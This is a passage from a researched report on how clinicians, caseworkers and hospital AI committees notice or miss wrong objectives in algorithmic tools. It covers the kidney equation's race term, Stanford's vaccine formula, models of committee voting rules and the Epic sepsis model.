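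The workers had two advantages. They could still see the correct records in another system, and they had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after a tool arrives will be as good at overruling it.

The workers made many good overrides in individual cases, but there is no sign that they realised the system was broken, and the fault stayed in place. They apparently saw a number that didn't fit a family, set it aside and took the next call. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs.

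The study also provides limited evidence about objectives, because it mostly treats the tool's intended score as the right answer. If a worker declined to investigate a family because they thought the two-year outcome was irrelevant, they would appear in this analysis to have failed to follow a correct score.

Good overrides may even make a wrong objective harder to find. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) report on two years of fieldwork at an agency where caseworkers had to do extra "repair work" to make up for the failings of its algorithms. They also describe earlier research in Allegheny County, where call screeners reduced the racial bias of the tool's recommendations by overriding some of them. The county's final decisions alone would therefore have understated the problem in the tool. If staff keep fixing the worst cases, managers have less reason to reconsider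 the objective.

### When experts follow a bad model

People sometimes follow a system despite having information that shows it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. They may act on a false alarm, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, means ignoring a useful system after seeing it make mistakes. According to the earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure, both common in hospitals, make automation bias worse.

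*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

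Some participants also saw an explanation, a heat map over the chest X-ray marking the areas the model had relied on. With a biased model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, compared with 11.3 points without the heat map, and that difference could easily be chance. The clinicians had the patient's history, test results and X-ray, so they had the information to disagree with the model.

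The objective in this experiment, predicting the correct diagnosis, was fine, and the fault was in the model. But the result still matters for anyone who hopes that experts will catch wrong objectives once they can see a model's logic. A doctor can dispute a stated claim such as "asthma lowers the risk of death", but a heat map shows only which parts of the input influenced a prediction, not how.

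Heat maps don't seem to add much even when the AI is helpful. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

These were image models, and newer systems can produce written explanations. Those explanations might make the systems' mistakes easier to dispute, or just more persuasive. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) suggests that clinicians fear the second possibility. Of 22 interview participants, 17 worried about AI giving wrong answers with great confidence, and a consultant surgeon doubted that junior doctors would feel able to question such answers. The interviews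 didn't test how often clinicians miss an error.

Asking people how much a tool affects them isn't reliable. One of Allegheny's call screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from not investigating to investigating after seeing a high score, although it was below the level at which an investigation is mandatory.

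### The kidney equation

Experts can also overlook a questionable proxy because they learned it in training. Measuring directly how well someone's kidneys filter blood is slow and expensive, so doctors usually estimate it with an equation based on creatinine (a waste product in the blood), age and sex. From 1999, the standard US equations also included race. The 2009 version raised the result for Black patients by 15.9%, so their kidneys appeared healthier than those of other people with the same age, sex and creatinine level.

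The race term in the kidney function equations came from studies in which Black participants had better filtration on average at a given creatinine level, a difference specialists often attributed to muscle mass. A technical reviewer who checked the equation against those measurements would have found that the race term improved the fit.

The race term in the kidney function estimate could also delay treatment. In the US, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated filtration falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 19 without the race term got 22 with it (19 × 1.159 ≈ 22). No doctor would find 22 implausible, and the patient had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

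Kidney specialists used equations of this kind for about two decades. Some objected, but much of the pressure for change came from medical students, who asked why race was in the formula and campaigned for their hospitals to remove it. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did so in 2017. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and later required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

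This is only partly a case of a wrong objective, because filtration was the right thing to estimate and the argument was about an input. The new equation slightly underestimates filtration in Black patients and slightly overestimates it in everyone else. But the old equation used race as a stand-in for something nobody had measured, and most of the profession had stopped asking what. The students knew enough medicine to understand the equation, and perhaps hadn't used it long enough to take it for granted. They still needed specialists to build the replacement and national bodies to make hospitals adopt it.

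### Why some errors stay out of sight

A clinician who sees patients one at a time will struggle to notice a pattern that exists only in averages. Suppose a score selects 30 of a doctor's 1,000 patients for extra help, and the five who belong to a disadvantaged group have, on average, one more chronic condition than the other 25. Obermeyer's team found about the same gap in the care management algorithm.

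Could the doctor notice? Assume that the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5 (a measure of how much patients differ from each other). The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

2.5 × √(1/5 + 1/25) ≈ 1.2,

which is larger than the gap of one condition. Even a doctor who sat down and counted would find no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction, about one time in five. The people whom the score wrongly left out wouldn't be on the list at all.

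An absurd output is much easier for a clinician to notice, because a single case can prompt questions. UK liver specialists, for instance, became suspicious of their national allocation score when it produced implausible predictions.

It also matters which experts an organisation asks. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) showed 12 parents and social workers pairs of cases and asked whether an algorithm should treat the two families alike. The participants showed little agreement in most scenarios. The group was too small to show how opinions divide in general, but the result is a reason not to treat one social worker on a committee as speaking for the whole profession.

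### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared domain experts with technical reviewers on the same wrong objective. The closest evidence, summarised by Kawakami and colleagues, comes from design workshops that Holten Møller and colleagues held with caseworkers from a public job placement service, data scientists and system developers. The data scientists were intent on predicting each person's risk of long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of help. This fits the idea that people who do the work are readier to question an objective. But the participants were designing a system, and nobody had established that either group's preferred objective was the right one.

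Most experiments on people working with AI can't show what domain experts notice and what they miss, because researchers usually count a decision as correct if it matches the label in the data. If that label is wrong, a nurse who goes along with it scores higher than one who recognizes the error. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan et al.) re-examined earlier experiments and found that only a small fraction looked at anything related to flawed labels.

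A fair test would give both groups a system with a label that researchers already know to be poor, such as cost in place of need, and count how many people object without being prompted. It would also have to control what they can see. The pneumonia doctors had a rule they could read, Allegheny's workers knew the objective but very little about the inputs, and Obermeyer's team had scores it could link to health records. Because of these differences, nobody can say how much of what each group noticed came from its training and how much from its access to information.

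## How membership and voting rules change what a committee catches

Even if doctors and other domain experts notice wrong objectives that technical reviewers miss, adding one of them to a review committee may change nothing, because a single objection is often not enough to stop a system. The expert may also say little or fail to convince anyone. Under some rules, adding an expert makes the committee catch fewer wrong objectives.

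### Every approval or any approval

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal passes from one reviewer to the next and goes ahead only if all of them approve it. In a polyarchy, approval from any one reviewer is enough. A hierarchy rejects more good proposals than a polyarchy but approves fewer bad ones.

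Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to committees. Suppose a committee has *n* members and needs *k* approvals, and each member independently approves a proposal with probability *p*. The probability that the committee approves it is

*h* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Members approve good proposals more often than bad ones, so *h* takes a higher value for good proposals (*h*₁) than for bad ones (*h*₂). Raising *k* lowers both.

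The best *k* maximises *h*₁ − β*h*₂, where β = (1 − α)*z*₂ / α*z*₁, α is the share of proposals that are good, *z*₁ is the gain from a good one and *z*₂ is the loss from a bad one. Majority rule is best if β = 1 and members make both kinds of error equally often. The committee should require more than a majority if β is above 1 and members approve bad proposals more often than they reject good ones. Reviewers who judge a model only against its own label will probably approve most wrong objectives and reject few sound ones, so a committee of them should require more than a majority whenever a wrong objective would do enough harm to raise β above 1.

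### An invented committee

Suppose three technical reviewers each independently catch a wrong objective 10% of the time. If each has a veto, a system with a wrong objective gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. The committee stops 27.1% of wrong objectives.

If a clinician who catches wrong objectives 50% of the time replaces one reviewer, a committee where any member can veto stops 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 59.5% of them. Under majority vote, it stops only 10%. Both technical reviewers object in 1% of cases, and exactly one of them joins the clinician in another 9%. In 81% of the cases where the clinician sees the problem, neither colleague does, so the clinician loses the vote.

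Vetoes also block sound systems. The last column of the table assumes that each member wrongly objects to 5% of them.

| Rule | Wrong objectives stopped by three technical reviewers | Wrong objectives stopped by two technical reviewers and a clinician | Sound systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can veto | 27.1% | 59.5% | 14.3% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| One approval is enough | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
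| Only the clinician can veto | n/a | 50% | 5% |

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 10 out of every 100 proposed systems have a wrong objective. Compared with majority vote, giving everyone a veto stops about 5 more of the wrong systems and blocks about 12 more of the sound ones. That is worthwhile only if launching a wrong system is at least 2.5 times as bad as blocking a sound one. Giving only the clinician a veto beats both majority vote and vetoes for everyone if launching a wrong system is between about 1 and 9 times as bad as blocking a sound one. But this assumes that the hospital knows who is good at catching wrong objectives, and nobody has measured that.

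Adding the clinician as a fourth member, instead of replacing someone, can make the committee stop fewer wrong objectives. Suppose the original committee needed three approvals, so that any of its three members could block a system. If the hospital adds the clinician but still requires three approvals, two members must object to block a system. The committee then stops 15% of wrong objectives, down from 27.1%, even though the clinician is five times as likely to notice one as any other member. Sah and Stiglitz prove that, when members are equally able, a larger committee that needs the same number of approvals approves more proposals, both good and bad.

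If the clinician replaces a technical reviewer but can only advise, the two members who can still veto will stop 19% of wrong objectives, unless the clinician's advice persuades one of them to veto more.

In the model, members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, which isn't always true when the question is what an AI system's objective should be. In Allegheny County, some child protection workers thought a two-year prediction was wrong for their job, but the county had chosen it deliberately. When people disagree about a system's purpose, they don't agree on which objectives are wrong, so a veto mainly determines whose view wins.

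### Members who miss the same things

These figures also assume that members make their mistakes independently. Three people who look at the same accuracy tests will tend to miss the same problems. If they always agree, three vetoes stop 10% of wrong objectives, the same as one reviewer would.

If the committee has a clinician and two technical reviewers who always agree with each other, vetoes stop 55% of wrong objectives, almost as many as before. Majority vote still stops 10%, but the clinician's vote no longer affects the result, because the other two always form a majority. The share that vetoes stop also depends on how much the clinician's knowledge overlaps with theirs. If the clinician notices everything they notice, their vetoes add nothing, and the committee stops 50%.

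Some experimental evidence suggests that similar people make similar mistakes. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict people's scores on a maths test from biographical details like those on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then compared the engineers' predictions for 20,000 new people with those people's real scores.

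The engineers were randomly divided into four groups. One got training data with realistic gaps in who was included, and another got data without those gaps. The other two got the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also got a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

Flawed data was the main cause of biased predictions. Women, members of minorities and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased programs than the others. (Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the study could easily have missed a difference for them.) But errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman cancelled out some errors that averaging those of two men tended to repeat.

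Diversity helped in this experiment because of the way the researchers combined people's work, even though no group was better at avoiding bias on its own. An average uses part of everyone's prediction, whereas a majority vote discards the losing side's view.

Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow it, and as a group they did worse than the engineers who got only the reminder. The reminder improved accuracy, mostly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased.

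The experiment provides little evidence about how well people notice wrong objectives, because all the participants were engineers and they had to predict a real test score that nobody disputed. But it does suggest that a committee shouldn't expect members to spot a problem simply because of their gender or ethnicity.

### Persuading the others

Committee members usually talk before they vote, which can help them stop wrong objectives but can also lead them to block sound systems. In the earlier example, a clinician and two independent technical reviewers decide by majority. If each reviewer who missed a problem has a 50% chance of being convinced when the clinician objects, the committee stops about 40% of wrong objectives, compared with 10% without discussion. If false alarms are equally convincing, it also blocks about 4% of sound systems, up from 0.7%.

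Pressure can also weaken a veto. If everyone has a veto but a clinician who objects alone gives in half the time, the share of wrong objectives stopped falls from 59.5% to about 39%. So a majority committee that listens to its clinician may do as well as a committee with vetoes that pressures its clinician to give in. Which of these is closer to real life depends on how groups treat information that only one member has.

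In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral ones and four bad ones.

When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though each group had every fact between its members and the students had been told that others might know things they didn't.

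Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because a group can see the best option only by combining its members' separate facts. Most groups chose the candidate with the most supporters at the start. After the discussion, members remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand. They learned little about the winner's weaknesses.

Seven groups with divided information did choose A, but each included at least two people who had preferred A before the discussion. When information was divided, nobody who started as A's only supporter won the group over, though across the whole experiment three groups chose a candidate who had started with a single supporter. The result for A is discouraging for a committee with one clinician, but the situations differ. Each student held a couple of minor facts, while a clinician may be able to explain the whole problem,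 as the pneumonia doctors did with asthma.

Groups often fail to share specialist information and tend to stick with what most members preferred at the start. This basic finding has held up well. *Quality of group decisions by board members* takes it from a 2012 meta-analysis in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies.

A group's decisions seem to depend more on what it hears from its specialists than on how long it talks. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many facts known to a single member came up.

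Committees can try to draw these facts out. *Uncovering hidden profiles* compared open discussion with devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's favoured option. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, and the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see. Leaders and recognised experts also share more of what only they know than members the group considers less capable, who can gain respect by repeating what everyone already accepts. It may therefore help if the chair introduces the clinician as the person who knows how patients reach the ward, and asks what the label leaves out.

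### Non-scientists on research ethics boards

Ethics boards have decades of experience with including non-scientists and outsiders. In the US, an institutional review board must approve most medical research on people. Federal rules require each board to include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one who has no other connection to the institution. The same person can fill both roles.

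Researchers have mostly found that ethics board members without scientific training concentrate on a narrow part of the work. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world. In those studies, members without scientific training mainly read the consent form, which tells participants what they are agreeing to. For the rest of a study, they relied heavily on the scientists, who often dominated discussions.

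The way boards assign work may contribute to this. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) examined meetings at eight leading US medical centres and found that the chair and the main reviewer, whom the board assigns to study a proposal closely, contributed a lot, while other members said little. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* and found that boards rarely made community members the main reviewer. When community members helped review a proposal, they were less active than others in the same role, though they paid more attention to confidentiality. When they had no assigned role, they were more active than their colleagues and mostly talked about consent.

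Research review boards can give the consent form attention that the study itself needs. In 104 reviews described by *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, boards asked for changes to the form in 88% of cases and did not compare risks with benefits in half of them. An AI committee could make the same mistake if it spent its meeting on the wording of a notice to patients and never asked what the system predicts.

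Accounts differ on how boards treat their non-scientists. Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* cites a survey of 32 members who were non-scientists or came from outside the institution. 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, although most had advanced degrees and they had served for 8.4 years on average. But according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, non-scientists on boards at the US National Institutes of Health reported that they contributed actively and that others listened. Even there, nearly three-quarters of non-scientists saw the consent form as their main duty, *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* found.

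A clear role seems to help. Tumilty and colleagues describe a study in which non-scientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their community. Klitzman interviewed the chair of one board that gives extra weight to community members and postpones a proposal if the consent form isn't clear. This gives those members something close to a veto, but only over the subject the board already expects them to discuss.

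These studies don't show whether outside members lead to better decisions, and Tumilty and colleagues found very little research on how membership affects what boards decide. Doctors often dominate ethics boards, so the findings probably apply better to how an AI committee would treat a patient or a junior nurse than to how it would treat a senior physician.

### Stanford's vaccine list

Doctors also differ among themselves in what they see, as Stanford Medicine found in December 2020, when the California hospital system had to decide which employees should get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Its residents and fellows were qualified doctors still in training, and many were treating COVID-19 patients. Only seven of the roughly 1,300 made the list, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020).

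Stanford's vaccine allocation formula was written by hand and used no machine learning. Officials studied public guidelines and then built a score that favoured employees who looked high-risk on paper (Government Technology, *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*). Tim Morrison, a director at the hospital, said that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on it for weeks. But Angela Primbas, a resident, told The Stanford Daily that residents, senior doctors, program directors and department chairs had no part in the decision (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*).

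The score combined age, facts about a person's job and public health guidance. The hospital told residents that they scored badly because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the formula, according to Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*. They presumably had no location because they move between departments during their training.

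*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) raises the question of what Stanford's vaccine formula was for. Preventing deaths and preventing infections are different aims. Older people are much more likely to die of COVID-19 if they catch it, so a formula meant to prevent deaths will weight age heavily and may put many young doctors near the back of the queue. But the formula apparently also ignored how much contact each person had with infected patients. That was a mistake under either aim, because a 68-year-old doctor who sees patients only by video is unlikely to catch the virus from them.

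It is unclear who first noticed the error. In an open letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the chief residents wrote that they understood someone had identified it on Tuesday, 15 December, and that a decision was made not to revise the plan before its release. If this is right, people with the power to fix the list knew about the error for days and left it in place.

On Friday, 18 December, about 100 residents and fellows protested at an event the hospital had planned to celebrate its first vaccinations. Morrison told them the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Stanford's leaders apologised the same day and promised to revise the plan immediately. A spokesperson said the new allocations would come out of the first 3,900 doses, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut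 out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Within a week, Stanford had replaced the original formula with one that gave weight to contact with patients. It also set up a new committee to consider the interests of everyone affected.

The residents had no veto and, by Primbas's account, no seat on the committee. They changed the formula for everybody, which makes this a successful challenge to its objective, but they did it by protesting in front of cameras.

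Infectious disease experts had helped to write Stanford's vaccine formula, and many of the people it favoured were doctors, so this was not simply a case of clinicians catching an error that administrators had missed. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported one resident's complaint that residents were the ones asked to put breathing tubes into patients, while some senior doctors joined them by video call. A senior doctor working from home could easily see nothing strange in a list that included other senior doctors.

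Rank doesn't explain everything either. A resident told the Los Angeles Times that the list had also passed over some critical care and infectious disease doctors (*Stanford 'neglecting its front-line workers' in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say*, 2020). What people could see depended on where they were working that month as well as on their seniority. A committee with five senior doctors who all work remotely would have much the same problem as one with the technical reviewers who always vote together. To learn about conditions on the wards, a committee needs a member who currently works there, and reserving a seat for a "clinician" doesn't guarantee that.

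The residents also had a personal reason to check the list, because it left them out, so this case doesn't show whether they caught the problem through medical knowledge or self-interest. Noticing it didn't require much medical knowledge. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to its staff, asked them to enter their age, job and level of training, and quickly seen who would get the vaccine. Anyone looking at a count by job would probably have asked why there were so few residents.

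Other hospitals in the area gave priority to employees with the most patient contact. The University of California, San Francisco, medical centre gathered a group to study the guidelines and included janitors among those it put first. Kaiser Permanente did much the same.

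## Hospital AI committees: who sits on them and what they have stopped

Many US hospitals now have a standing committee review AI tools before anyone uses them on patients. Some committees can reject a tool or switch it off later, which is more power than Stanford's residents had over the vaccine formula. But in the few cases where the reasons are public, the committee acted because of how a vendor would use patient data, or because a model stopped working properly when the patient population changed. No hospital committee seems to have publicly rejected a tool because it was designed to predict the wrong thing. In the best-documented case, Epic Systems redesigned its own sepsis alert model, and hospitals could mostly decide only whether to use it.

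### How four health systems organise the review

Duke Health in North Carolina has one of the most detailed arrangements. Its committee, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, reviews, approves and manages the predictive models that Duke uses in patient care. In 2022 it was following 52 models, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

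Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 people, including five physicians, two nurses, a pharmacist and a lawyer. A statistician, Michael Pencina, and a physician, Eric Poon, co-chair the committee. Three subcommittees do the detailed work on regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. A biostatistician and a physician from the obstetrics department co-chair the evaluation subcommittee, so a domain expert is present while people are deciding how to test a model, when it is still easy to ask what the model should be tested against.

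Each model goes through four phases, with a checkpoint before it can move on. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the first two. In the first, developers test the model on past records. In the second, a "silent evaluation", the model scores current patients but nobody acts on the scores. The third phase is a study of the model's effect on care, and the fourth is general use. The silent phase could expose a wrong objective as well as poor accuracy, because doctors can check whether the patients the model picked are the ones they meant to help.

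CommonSpirit Health, which has about 150 hospitals, uses a single large committee. *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a July 2026 panel of health executives, says the committee's 25 members come from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. They have rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and a dashboard tracks the 260 active tools.

Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals and more than 400 clinics, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee rather than create an AI committee. Mixed groups called PULSE teams evaluate, approve and carry out AI projects in their own areas, and aim to get from an idea to a decision within 30 days. These teams should know their areas well, but because they have to deliver the projects they approve, they may be reluctant to conclude that a project's aim was wrong.

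WellSpan Health, a smaller system with nine hospitals, develops tools jointly with vendors and sets criteria in advance for going ahead. It has 21 tools in use. One, a telephone assistant called ANNA, handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. People review ANNA's calls before WellSpan allows it more autonomy.

| System | Who decides | When they review | After launch | Refusals made public |
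|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Committee of 14 with three subcommittees | At checkpoints from development onwards | Staff review models periodically | No count |
| CommonSpirit | Committee of 25 | When someone proposes a use | Dashboard tracks 260 tools | 17 |
| Intermountain | PULSE teams, under existing board committees | Within about 30 days of an idea | Same teams carry out the project | No count |
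| WellSpan | Managers working with vendors | Against criteria set in advance | People review calls before autonomy increases | No count |

None of these descriptions gives a voting rule, although a clinician's objection counts for much more if one member can block a tool than if 13 of 25 votes decide. The descriptions come from the health systems themselves, mostly from executives speaking at a conference, so they are better evidence of how the committees are supposed to work than of what would happen in a dispute.

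Some researchers would replace part of this judgement with fixed rules. *AEGIS* proposes a monitoring system for medical AI and compares it with Duke's committee. The system measures each new version of a model against set performance levels, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. This would be quicker and more consistent than a meeting, but a model with a wrong label could pass every time.

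### What the refusals were about

CommonSpirit has said publicly that its committee dropped the vendor of an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. They were renegotiating the contract, and the vendor couldn't meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. Daniel Barchi, the chief information officer, recalled telling the company it was out.

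So the committee can turn away a commercial supplier, which many advisory bodies could not do. But nobody seems to have objected to what the scribe was for or how it wrote notes. CommonSpirit hasn't published the reasons for its other refusals. Some of them may well have concerned objectives, but without the reasons we can learn little from the 17 refusals about what the committee notices.

Even the refusal rate is uncertain. If the 260 active tools and the 17 rejected uses had all gone through the same review, the committee would have refused about 6%. But some of the tools may be older than the committee, and a team that expects a refusal may never submit its proposal.

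Intermountain comes closer to asking about objectives. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, says the first test for any proposal is whether it advances the organisation's mission, and that a proposal which fails is "off the table immediately". This test is useful, but it applies to a proposal's stated purpose, so it can miss a flaw in the label an algorithm is trained to predict. The care management algorithm whose label was cost in place of health need would have passed, because helping very sick patients is plainly part of a hospital's mission.

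Allen's own example of a failure was a different kind of mistake. A nurse had written that housekeeping had turned over a room, and an AI tool summarised this as the care team having "cleaned the patient". The tool was meant to summarise the record accurately and didn't, an error that anyone who read the note could recognise.

Committees refuse tools over data terms more easily than over objectives, probably for a practical reason. A lawyer can read a contract and say whether it allows the vendor to reuse patient records. To challenge an objective, the committee needs to know exactly which past cases counted as a "yes", and it needs someone who can explain which patients that definition leaves out. Vendors don't always disclose the definition, and the explanation may depend on having the right nurse or doctor at the meeting.

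Published guidance gives committees little help with this. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 articles proposing ways to govern healthcare AI. Most mentioned the need for clear objectives only briefly, and only a few explained what to do about it. One of the more useful suggestions was to write down in advance what would count as clinical success, such as a particular patient outcome. A committee could then compare that outcome with the label and ask why they differ.

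*From model failure to system harm* (2026) goes further and makes this the first gate in its proposed safety process. Clinicians would have to justify a model's target and any proxies before anyone trains it, and again after any important change. This is a proposal, so there are no results yet. It could apply to the AI system that CommonSpirit's emergency departments in Arizona use to identify possible victims of human trafficking. Barchi is especially proud of this system and says it recognises patterns that no individual clinician could reliably catch. At the first gate, the committee would ask which past patients the developers had counted as victims. If they counted only those whom staff had recognised, the model might learn to find similar patients and keep missing the kinds of victims staff had always missed. CommonSpirit may have dealt with this, but its public account doesn't cover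 the training data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to be warned of sepsis before their staff would notice it themselves. In 2018 Epic, whose software runs the medical records of many US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

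Three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Its governing committee for clinical AI stopped using the model behind the alerts because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Patients with a fever had become much more likely to have COVID-19. Finlayson and colleagues explained the decision a year later in a letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

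The nurses were right about the number of alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the period three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the period three weeks after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
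| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the increase in the last row arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can't explain all of it. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the 953 alerts would have come to only 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase came from new patients or from changes in the scores. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the extra alerts were correct, but some probably were, since COVID-19 made many people extremely ill.

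The problem arose because the patient data changed between February and April, while the model's objective stayed the same. The Michigan committee handled it well. Nurses noticed a change in their work and reported it, and the committee, which had the power to stop the alerts, did so within weeks.

#### Faults that predated the pandemic

The pause did not fix the model's older problems. In 2021 a team at Michigan used pre-pandemic records to publish the first external validation, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used. The model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, figures that *From Algorithm to Bedside* repeats in a guide for clinicians. An early warning is meant for patients whom doctors have not given timely antibiotics, and the model flagged only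 183 such patients among the 2,552 with sepsis.

In 2024, a second Michigan team examined a deeper problem suggested by that last number. They tested the model using only the scores it produced before a doctor had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, for instance by ordering a blood culture. The AUC fell from 0.62 to about 0.5, which suggests that much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from the doctors' own orders.

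Suppose ten patients have sepsis and doctors have already ordered antibiotics for eight of them. A model that flags only the patients with antibiotic orders will detect 80% of the cases but help nobody, because doctors are already treating those patients. A technical reviewer who compares the model's scores with the final diagnoses will conclude that it performs well.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list three things that may have gone wrong with the original model. It used antibiotics as predictors. Its developers compared it with labels that didn't come from clinical criteria. (Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid.) It also didn't transfer well between hospitals.

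The last of these is a matter of accuracy. The label is part of the objective, so the billing codes were strictly a problem with the objective. The antibiotics are harder to classify because they were an input, and removing an input doesn't change what a model is trained to predict. But they were a good predictor only because the objective gave the model credit for cases that doctors had already found. If the objective had been to find sepsis that nobody had yet recognised, an antibiotic order would have been nearly useless as a predictor, and the developers would have had little reason to keep it. So the objective was wrong here too, because it rewarded the model for agreeing with doctors when the hospital wanted it to detect sepsis before they did.

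A nurse or doctor could have described the problem without statistics, by saying that the alert went off after they had already started treatment. There is no record of whether anyone at Michigan told the committee this. The complaint that led to the pause was about the number of alerts. Researchers with both medical and technical training found the problems with the label and the antibiotics. One of them, Karandeep Singh, also chaired Michigan's AI committee.

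#### The redesign

Epic released a new version in 2022. According to Wong and colleagues, it dealt with the earlier concerns about method and allowed each hospital to adjust the model using its own past patients. They tested it at four health systems, Michigan among them, on 227,091 hospital visits:

| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

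The researchers also repeated the test that the original model had done poorly on, counting only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. This time the AUC hardly changed, at between 0.80 and 0.90. When the new model detected a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians, depending on the hospital. This is good evidence that the redesign fixed the main fault.

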